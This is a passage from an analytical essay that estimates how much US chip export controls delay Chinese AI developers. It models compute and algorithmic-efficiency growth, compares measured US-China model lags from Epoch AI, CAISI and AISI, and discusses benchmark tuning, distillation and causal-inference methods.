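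*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the MIRI post, lists only two to eight models for each of the fitted lines behind these numbers. The compute requirement fell twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold a year at another. A critic in the comments argued that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44× a year but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's own forecast for one benchmark score implied a 13-fold fall in compute over the next year, so the two disagreed less than it first seemed.

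The remaining disagreement is partly about what to count. In 2024, Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, while MIRI included later stages of training. MIRI also measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on a stronger model's output. This measure suits Chinese developers better as long as American ones are ahead. But later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, which makes the gains look larger than they are.

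Better data may account for more of the efficiency gain than better algorithms do. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on efficiency, thinks both data and scale matter. His best guess for the overall gain is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

The next table combines these rates with compute growth of 2.5 times a year. Delays are in months.

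| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Loss of 37% | Loss of half | Loss of four-fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 times | 6.0 | 9.1 | 21.1 |
| 3 times | 7.5 times | 2.8 | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| 6 times | 15 times | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 16 times | 40 times | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 60 times | 150 times | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Efficiency estimates differ by a factor of twenty, but the resulting estimates of the delay from halving compute differ by a factor of only 2.5, from 1.7 to 4.1 months. At the sixfold rate, the delay is about three months, a substantial part of the average gap between Chinese and American models, which Epoch AI puts at seven months since 2023.

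### One-time losses and slower growth

A one-time loss of compute causes a constant delay only if the developer then grows from the smaller base at its old rate, so that it always lacks the same share of the compute it would have had. If it loses a fixed number of chips and then buys as many as before, the delay shrinks over time. For a developer with no other source of chips, losing the A800 and H800 (71 percent of legally bought foreign compute) would have meant a delay of 5.5 months at the end of 2023, assuming 15-fold annual growth. Measured against the 2026 total, the same loss is equivalent to a delay of about a week.

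A rule that slows growth causes a delay that widens:

Delay in years = years of growth × (ln(observed growth factor) ÷ ln(slower growth factor) − 1)

The table assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year in every case. If compute grows by a factor of 1.58 a year instead of 2.5, a developer needs two years to achieve what used to be one year's growth. After one year at the slower pace, it has 37 percent less compute than it would have had, and after three years, 75 percent less. Each column shows how many months late a developer reaches the level it would otherwise have reached after one, two or three years.

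| What the rule does | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes half of all compute, with growth unchanged | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Slows compute growth from 2.5 to 2 times a year | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Slows compute growth from 2.5 to 1.58 times a year | 2.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Removes half and slows growth to 1.58 times a year | 6.1 | 8.6 | 11.0 |

A ban on one chip is closer to a one-time loss of compute. A fixed performance limit slows growth, because each new generation of American chips exceeds it by more. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory also slow growth, by limiting how fast Chinese factories can expand.

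### When research needs compute

A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments to test new methods, so its efficiency should improve more slowly too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research to describe this:

Yearly percentage gain in efficiency ∝ (experiment compute)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because each gain makes the next one harder, efficiency improves at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is λ ÷ β times that of experiment compute.

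Losing compute then does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through worse algorithms. The long-run delay is the same as if efficiency did not improve at all:

Delay in years = ln(observed compute ÷ counterfactual compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of physical compute)

In this model, compute drives all progress, so only growth in compute can make up for lost compute. At 2.5-fold growth, halving a developer's compute delays it by nine months instead of three. The full delay takes time to build up because the developer keeps the methods it already has.

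Research also depends on people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute with a combination of compute and researchers:

Research input = (experiment compute)^0.33 × (researchers)^0.67

The exponents come from an estimate for OpenAI, which also puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95. With these exponents, a developer that lost half its experiment compute could compensate by hiring 41 percent more researchers of the same quality. But the extra researchers would not make up for smaller training runs. The equation also assumes that people can always replace experiments at this rate. If some ideas can be tested only on a large cluster, hiring more people helps much less.

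With these exponents, a 1 percent loss of compute eventually lowers efficiency by about 0.31 percent (0.95 × 0.33), which makes the delay 31 percent longer than the lost compute alone would. The table shows the delay in months under each of the three views of research, assuming 15-fold growth in effective compute.

| What drives efficiency | Loss of 37% | Loss of half | Loss of four-fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
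| Nothing that depends on the developer's compute | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| People and compute, with the exponents for OpenAI | 2.7 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Compute alone | 6.0 | 9.1 | 21.1 |

The middle row assumes that much of the efficiency gain comes from outside the company. If its staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, the exponents would account for only a 1.8-fold yearly gain, so the rest of the sixfold gain would have to come from sources such as published research. A developer that had to produce the whole gain itself would lose about six months if its compute were halved.

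The choice of model matters even more when compute growth slows. If compute drives all progress, halving its growth rate halves the pace of progress, and a level due in three years takes six. Including researchers changes this only slightly: the pace falls by about 45 percent, according to Whitfill and colleagues. The level then takes about five and a half years, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay was only seven months in the earlier table, where efficiency improved regardless of compute.

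To test part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of model within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in each family share methods but differ in training compute. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was fairly steady over four orders of magnitude. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption that makes the estimated delays so long, that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

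Other research on that link has reached mixed conclusions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both can be right if most improvements take little compute to find but a few of the most valuable ones take a lot.

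The table below converts the five stricter rules considered earlier into months of delay, assuming that each rule would have removed a constant share of China's compute and that buyers would have replaced none of it.

| Case | Months if efficiency improves regardless | Months if compute drives all progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No A800 or H800 sales | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| No H20 or MI308X sales | 0.4 | 1.2 |
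| Half as much smuggling | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| No TSMC dies for Huawei | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| No remote access | 2.0 | 5.9 |

These are national averages based on the 2026 total, so they understate the delay for a company that depended on one type of chip.

### Do large-scale gains reach small budgets?

Some methods save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low performance target and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They estimate that the innovations they reviewed from 2012 to 2023 together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 100 at small compute budgets but about 3,360 at 2023 budgets.

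They conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms. But a Chinese company that lost half its chips would keep nearly all the benefit of modern methods. The small budgets in the experiments were around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, whereas V4-Pro took about 10²⁵, and half of that is still millions of times larger.

The finding matters more for interpreting past efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, two changes whose value grew with compute. Much of the measured gain may therefore have come from larger compute budgets. If 88 percent of today's sixfold gain also depended on compute growth, halving a developer's compute would delay it by about eight months instead of three. Eight months is probably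 too high, because the 88 percent includes the one-time gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

This result calls for caution because the experiments were small and, as Epoch AI points out, the conclusions extrapolate from them by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effect of better data. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

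### Does scarcity force efficiency?

If a shortage of chips pushes developers to use them better, a stricter rule would cause less delay than the formula predicts. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes this argument using Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent trained on H20s. It describes how Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design and 16-bit numbers, and split the model's data across many chips. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, but the H20's arithmetic speed is closer to 15 percent of the H100's, so Tencent had a larger handicap to overcome than the paper suggests.

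However, a chip shortage did not prompt the invention of the methods Tencent used. The 16-bit format came from Google and the software for splitting the model came from Microsoft, and both companies had plenty of compute. DeepSeek is better evidence for the argument, since it developed new methods and designed V3 around the H800's slow links. Epoch AI adds that companies with few chips have more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of compute. Companies planning much larger training runs lose more if an experiment fails, so they may keep using familiar methods.

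Openness may also explain part of the efficiency. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open approach to AI has helped its laboratories stay close to the frontier despite their compute constraints. Most publish their models, and wide use leads to further improvements. The laboratories could have taken the same open approach if they had had more chips.

The main reply is that efficient methods also help developers with more chips. If an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the American company still has ten times the effective compute. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American companies can copy them. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute innovate faster overall, because experiments need compute and richer companies can pay more for talent. It concludes that efficiency probably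 can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

That reply is about who leads, but a delay estimate compares the same Chinese developer under two different rules. For the second question, what matters is how much more efficient the shortage made the developer than it would otherwise have been:

Delay in years = (ln(observed compute ÷ counterfactual compute) − ln(extra efficiency factor)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

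If losing half its chips made a developer 20 percent more efficient, the delay would fall from 3.1 months to 2.3. The gain would have to reach 100 percent to eliminate the delay. V3's low training cost isn't enough to estimate this gain, because nobody knows how efficient DeepSeek would have been with more H100s. It might have used many of the same methods to train a larger model.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will look for algorithms that need much less compute, which would make chip controls less relevant. Such a breakthrough is possible, but it would eliminate the delay only if China would not have made it without the chip shortage.

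### The best model and the number of users

The formula estimates when a developer can train a model of a given quality, but losing chips also limits how many people can use the model and how many agents (copies working through long tasks on their own) the developer can run. With half as many chips to run its models, a developer can handle about half as much work per day, even if its best model is only three months late.

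Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold growth, a developer would need 5.5 months to recover from losing half its serving capacity. Older models also become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, through competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms. A developer short of chips can therefore serve more users by offering a model that is no longer the best.

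Companies can also protect training by cutting the compute they use to serve users. Epoch AI reported in July 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving and keep their Nvidia chips for training. On ChinaTalk's workload estimate (128,000 H100e for training and 431,000 for serving), losing half of this compute but keeping all the training chips would cut serving capacity by 65 percent. This might hardly delay the best models at first, but the companies would lose revenue that could have paid for more chips.

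The Chinese government could protect the best model further by pooling chips from many owners. CSIS argues that China's national total of compute matters less than whether it can concentrate enough in one laboratory. It judges that China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but expects pooling to fail eventually if a single frontier model requires millions of chips by 2030.

When AI agents do part of the research, a developer that runs fewer agents to keep all its training chips still improves its next model more slowly. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the speedup from AI-assisted research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years.

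## Measured lags and before-and-after comparisons

Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. This lag compares Chinese developers with American ones, so it doesn't measure how much export controls have delayed China. China could have been seven months behind even without the controls, or the controls could have delayed it by more than seven months if it would otherwise have taken the lead.

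### How to measure a lag

The basic calculation needs two dates:

Lag = date a Chinese model reached a given score − date a US model first reached it

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones for every day since early 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It takes the best Chinese model available each day and finds when American models reached the same level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Based on the published scores, the shortest came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

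A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, slightly above what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March, so the lag was four months. By mid-December no Chinese model had clearly beaten Qwen3's score, and the lag had grown to between eight and nine months. Measuring only on the day a strong Chinese model appears therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over all days.

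A gap in points can also change differently from a lag in months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Its figures also show the American frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so gaining 8 points normally takes almost seven months. The mismatch is probably due to a sudden leap by American developers. A leap widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without Chinese developers matching it.

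### The current figures

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is one of two government bodies that publish their own measurements. It tests leading Chinese models as they appear. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

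The comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only hacking and related tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months for the same two Chinese models. The measured lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models in general capabilities at four to eight months, based on other organizations' data.

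| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, every day from 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and GPT-5 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |
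| AISI | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 to 8 |

Comparing open and closed models is close to comparing China and the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But an American open model can shorten the open-weight lag without any Chinese progress.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability from the questions it answers correctly:

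Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(task difficulty − model ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Public mathematics tests show almost none of that difference because they are too easy for both models. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on them, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, which included neither PortBench nor the private reasoning test that CAISI used.

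CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so it might have an interest in finding a large lag, which would help defend export controls. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and ran both models with the settings their developers recommended. For GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. Its private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

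The shorter lag AISI measured may be specific to hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities and says its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026.

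Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same network attack. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, full control over what the target runs, while the best American models did so on about half. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

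### Score gaps that look like lags

News reports often quote differences in scores or rankings, which are hard to convert into time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 3 percent in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The estimate is based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Near the top of a scale, a 2.3-point difference could represent a few weeks of progress or a year.

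The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is an even clearer example of how changing a test can change the measured gap. On October 26, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was within 3 points of the best American model. Two days later the company replaced much of its index, and the gap became 12 points, although neither model had changed. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 60 percent of the new index comes from private tests or tests with hidden answers, and tasks for AI agents count for more.

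By late November the gap was 18 points, this time because Anthropic had released a better model. Rankings are just as unstable. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

### The lag and the dates of the rules

A rule can't affect models until developers run short of the chips it covers. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after BIS had banned exports to China of the H800s used to train it. The final training run was short, so the company spent most of that time on experiments and other work using chips it already had. Stockpiles lengthen the delay. The table allows for both development time and stockpiles, and the dates in its second column are rough.

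| Rule | When it could first affect new models | Lag measured then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022, first chip rule | 2023 and 2024, but weakly, since the A800 and H800 stayed on sale | 14 months in May 2024 |
| October 2023, ban on the A800 and H800 | 2025, as existing clusters became too small | 4 months in January and July 2025; 8 to 9 in December |
| December 2024, memory and tools | 2026, after Huawei used up its stockpile | 8 months in April 2026; 6 in June |
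| April 2025, H20 restriction | Late 2025, and only briefly | 8 to 9 months in December 2025 |
| January 2026, H200 sales allowed | 2027, since deliveries began only in August | None yet |
| November 2026, remote access | Early 2027 | None yet |

The lag narrowed sharply between May 2024 and January 2025. Since then it has moved between about four and nine months without a clear trend. On cyber tasks, the lag seems to have narrowed between 2025 and 2026. General capability shows no similar narrowing. CAISI found lags of six and eight months in 2026, longer than the four months Epoch AI found in mid-2025, though the two organizations use different tests.

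R1 came from a company that still had its H800s, so its success mainly shows what Chinese developers could do with chips that the first rule allowed. The narrowing therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed, as is sometimes claimed. The longer lag of late 2025 could be explained equally well by a delayed effect of the October 2023 rule or by rapid American progress, since Google and OpenAI both released much stronger models in November and December.

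The remote-access rule shows early signs of having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of surplus computing capacity in Asian data centers. The surplus suggests that some Chinese customers have left. The article says the lag could reach nine months but gives no calculation. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the long-run average.

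### Models tuned to benchmarks

Developers can raise a model's test score without making the model much more useful, by training on similar questions or on the test itself. If Chinese developers do this more, the lag looks shorter than it is.

The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese developers' own benchmark results understate their lag. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI placed it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But American companies choose flattering benchmarks too. SPAR (2026), an AI research program, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between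 American and Chinese companies. It also found that the measured US lead varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

The gap may be larger on private tests because Chinese models have seen more of the public questions. They may also be weaker at long tasks, which take more computing power to train for and which private tests happen to emphasize. However, one test in the new Artificial Analysis index has agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on it than every other model.

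### Training on American models' outputs

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets the follower skip some of the expensive trial and error that produced those answers, so it works like a gain in efficiency. If distillation doubled a developer's efficiency, it would shorten the lag by about three months according to the delay formula, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

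On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. The two positions are partly compatible, because a laboratory could have used American outputs without owing most of its progress to them. The accusation also doesn't show how many months distillation saved.

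The test results give only indirect evidence. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyber exploits than on general tests. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, which leaves fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may also have trained the model less on hacking, or had too little compute for the long practice runs that such skills require.

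Distillation can hide the effect of the controls, because a developer short of chips can make up some of the loss by copying. But it also means that stricter chip rules alone would have had less effect than the growth models predict. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with American developers' decision to hide their models' reasoning.

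### Money, people and the moving frontier

Chinese developers would probably trail American ones even with unlimited access to chips, because they earn far less and can't spend as much on computing. Mistral, the leading French developer, is a rough comparison. It could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, yet its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 four months earlier. Access to chips is evidently not enough, and China's supply of engineers and its crowded domestic market must matter a good deal.

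Published research shortens the lag whatever the chip rules are. American and Chinese laboratories read each other's papers and can study each other's open models, so a follower gets many improvements without paying for the experiments.

The lag also depends on how fast American developers move. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. Chinese developers could keep the lag constant only by speeding up as much as the Americans did. A constant lag since 2024 is therefore compatible with both very fast Chinese progress and a capability gap that has more than doubled.

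Export controls may speed up American developers, since chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to them. This would lengthen the lag without slowing Chinese developers.

### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

Economists have two standard methods for separating a rule's effect from everything else that happened at the same time. Difference-in-differences compares a group that the rule affected with one that it did not:

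Estimated effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

The comparison group stands in for what would have happened without the rule. This works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and if the rule had no effect on the comparison group.

The H20 restriction of April 2025 shows what goes wrong with before-and-after comparisons. The table uses Epoch AI's scores, with the best Chinese model as the affected group and the best American model as the comparison group.

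| Period | China's gain | US gain | Estimated effect on China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of April to end of July 2025 | 5.9 points | About 1 point | About +5 points |
| End of April to mid-December 2025 | 5.9 points | 7.2 points | −1.3 points |

The restriction seems to have helped China a great deal when judged in July, but to have harmed it slightly when judged in December. Neither result means much, because each depends on which company happened to release a model shortly before the cutoff. The uncertainty in a single score is also larger than the effect estimated in December. For example, Epoch AI's range for Alibaba's July model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. American developers are a poor comparison group, since the rules affect their own supply of chips.

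Synthetic control compares the affected unit with a weighted average of several units that the rule did not affect. Researchers choose the weights so that the average closely matches the affected unit before the rule. If the two diverge afterward, the difference is the estimated effect. For Chinese developers, the average might combine Mistral with some smaller American developers.

The method needs a long record from before the rule, but Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, three months after the first chip controls. It also needs comparison developers that resemble the Chinese ones in money, staff and strategy, and there are hardly any. Later rules are also hard to study, because BIS changed the controls so often that each new rule began before the effects of the previous one had appeared. No study appears to have used either method to estimate how chip controls changed Chinese AI developers'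 lag.

A comparison among Chinese companies would be more promising. The November 2026 rule should hurt developers that rent chips abroad more than those that use their own or Huawei's. If ByteDance and Zhipu slowed down in 2027 while DeepSeek did not, that would be fairly good evidence of an effect. But the comparison would include very few companies, and most of them don't publish enough about their hardware to show how much each one lost.

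### What experts conclude

Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3 percent figure, says China's progress "casts further doubt on the long-term sustainability of US technological supremacy in AI." The Business Times adds that the gains raise questions about how useful the chip restrictions are. Lea attributes the gains to Chinese expertise and to researchers' skill in adapting models to domestic hardware. Both factors are real, but a small gap doesn't show that the controls had little effect, because without them the gap might have been even smaller or in China's favor.

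Chris Miller's scenario, in which SMIC faces no controls on chipmaking tools, implies a much larger effect. But it concerns hardware, where the controls' effects are easier to trace, and he doesn't say how many months the controls set Chinese models back.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, questions whether China is catching up at all. She points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Several people in Washington told her that the US should tighten controls so that it has a large enough lead to slow its own AI development safely. When she asked how large that lead should be, nobody had a clear answer. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, by contrast, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in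 The Korea Times.

These disagreements are partly about the size of the lag and partly about what purpose it serves. None of the judgments includes an estimate of how many months the controls added to the lag, which is the number needed to decide on stricter rules.

### Does the observed lag fit the modeled delay?

The growth models link compute to time, so they also predict how far a developer with less compute should lag behind its rival. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a roughly fivefold gap in effective compute.

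The gap in physical compute is often larger than the measured lag implies. OpenAI spent at least 23 times as much on research compute as Zhipu, which by the formula should have put Zhipu about 14 months behind. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind. To make up the difference, Zhipu would have needed to get about six times as much from each unit of compute as OpenAI did. The comparison is rough because the spending figures are older than the model.

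Comparing single training runs gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative. DeepSeek's pre-training of V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as many, and the model reached a similar level eight and a half months later. To close that gap, efficiency would have had to improve about 15-fold a year, which is within the published range and close to MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold for followers. Including the later stages of V4 Pro's training would lower the rate.

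The observed lags therefore fit a model in which followers catch up quickly, helped by published methods and perhaps by distillation. They fit poorly with the view that a developer's own compute drives all its progress, because then even a fivefold shortage would put it almost two years behind.

This points toward the shorter of the earlier estimates, a delay of about two months or less for each of the five stricter rules. Delays that short would not be detectable in the historical record, because the lag has changed by four or five months within half a year. If the longer estimates were right, completely ending remote access could add almost six months, which should be noticeable. But Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation only weeks before the remote-access rule, so either could be the cause of a longer lag in 2027.
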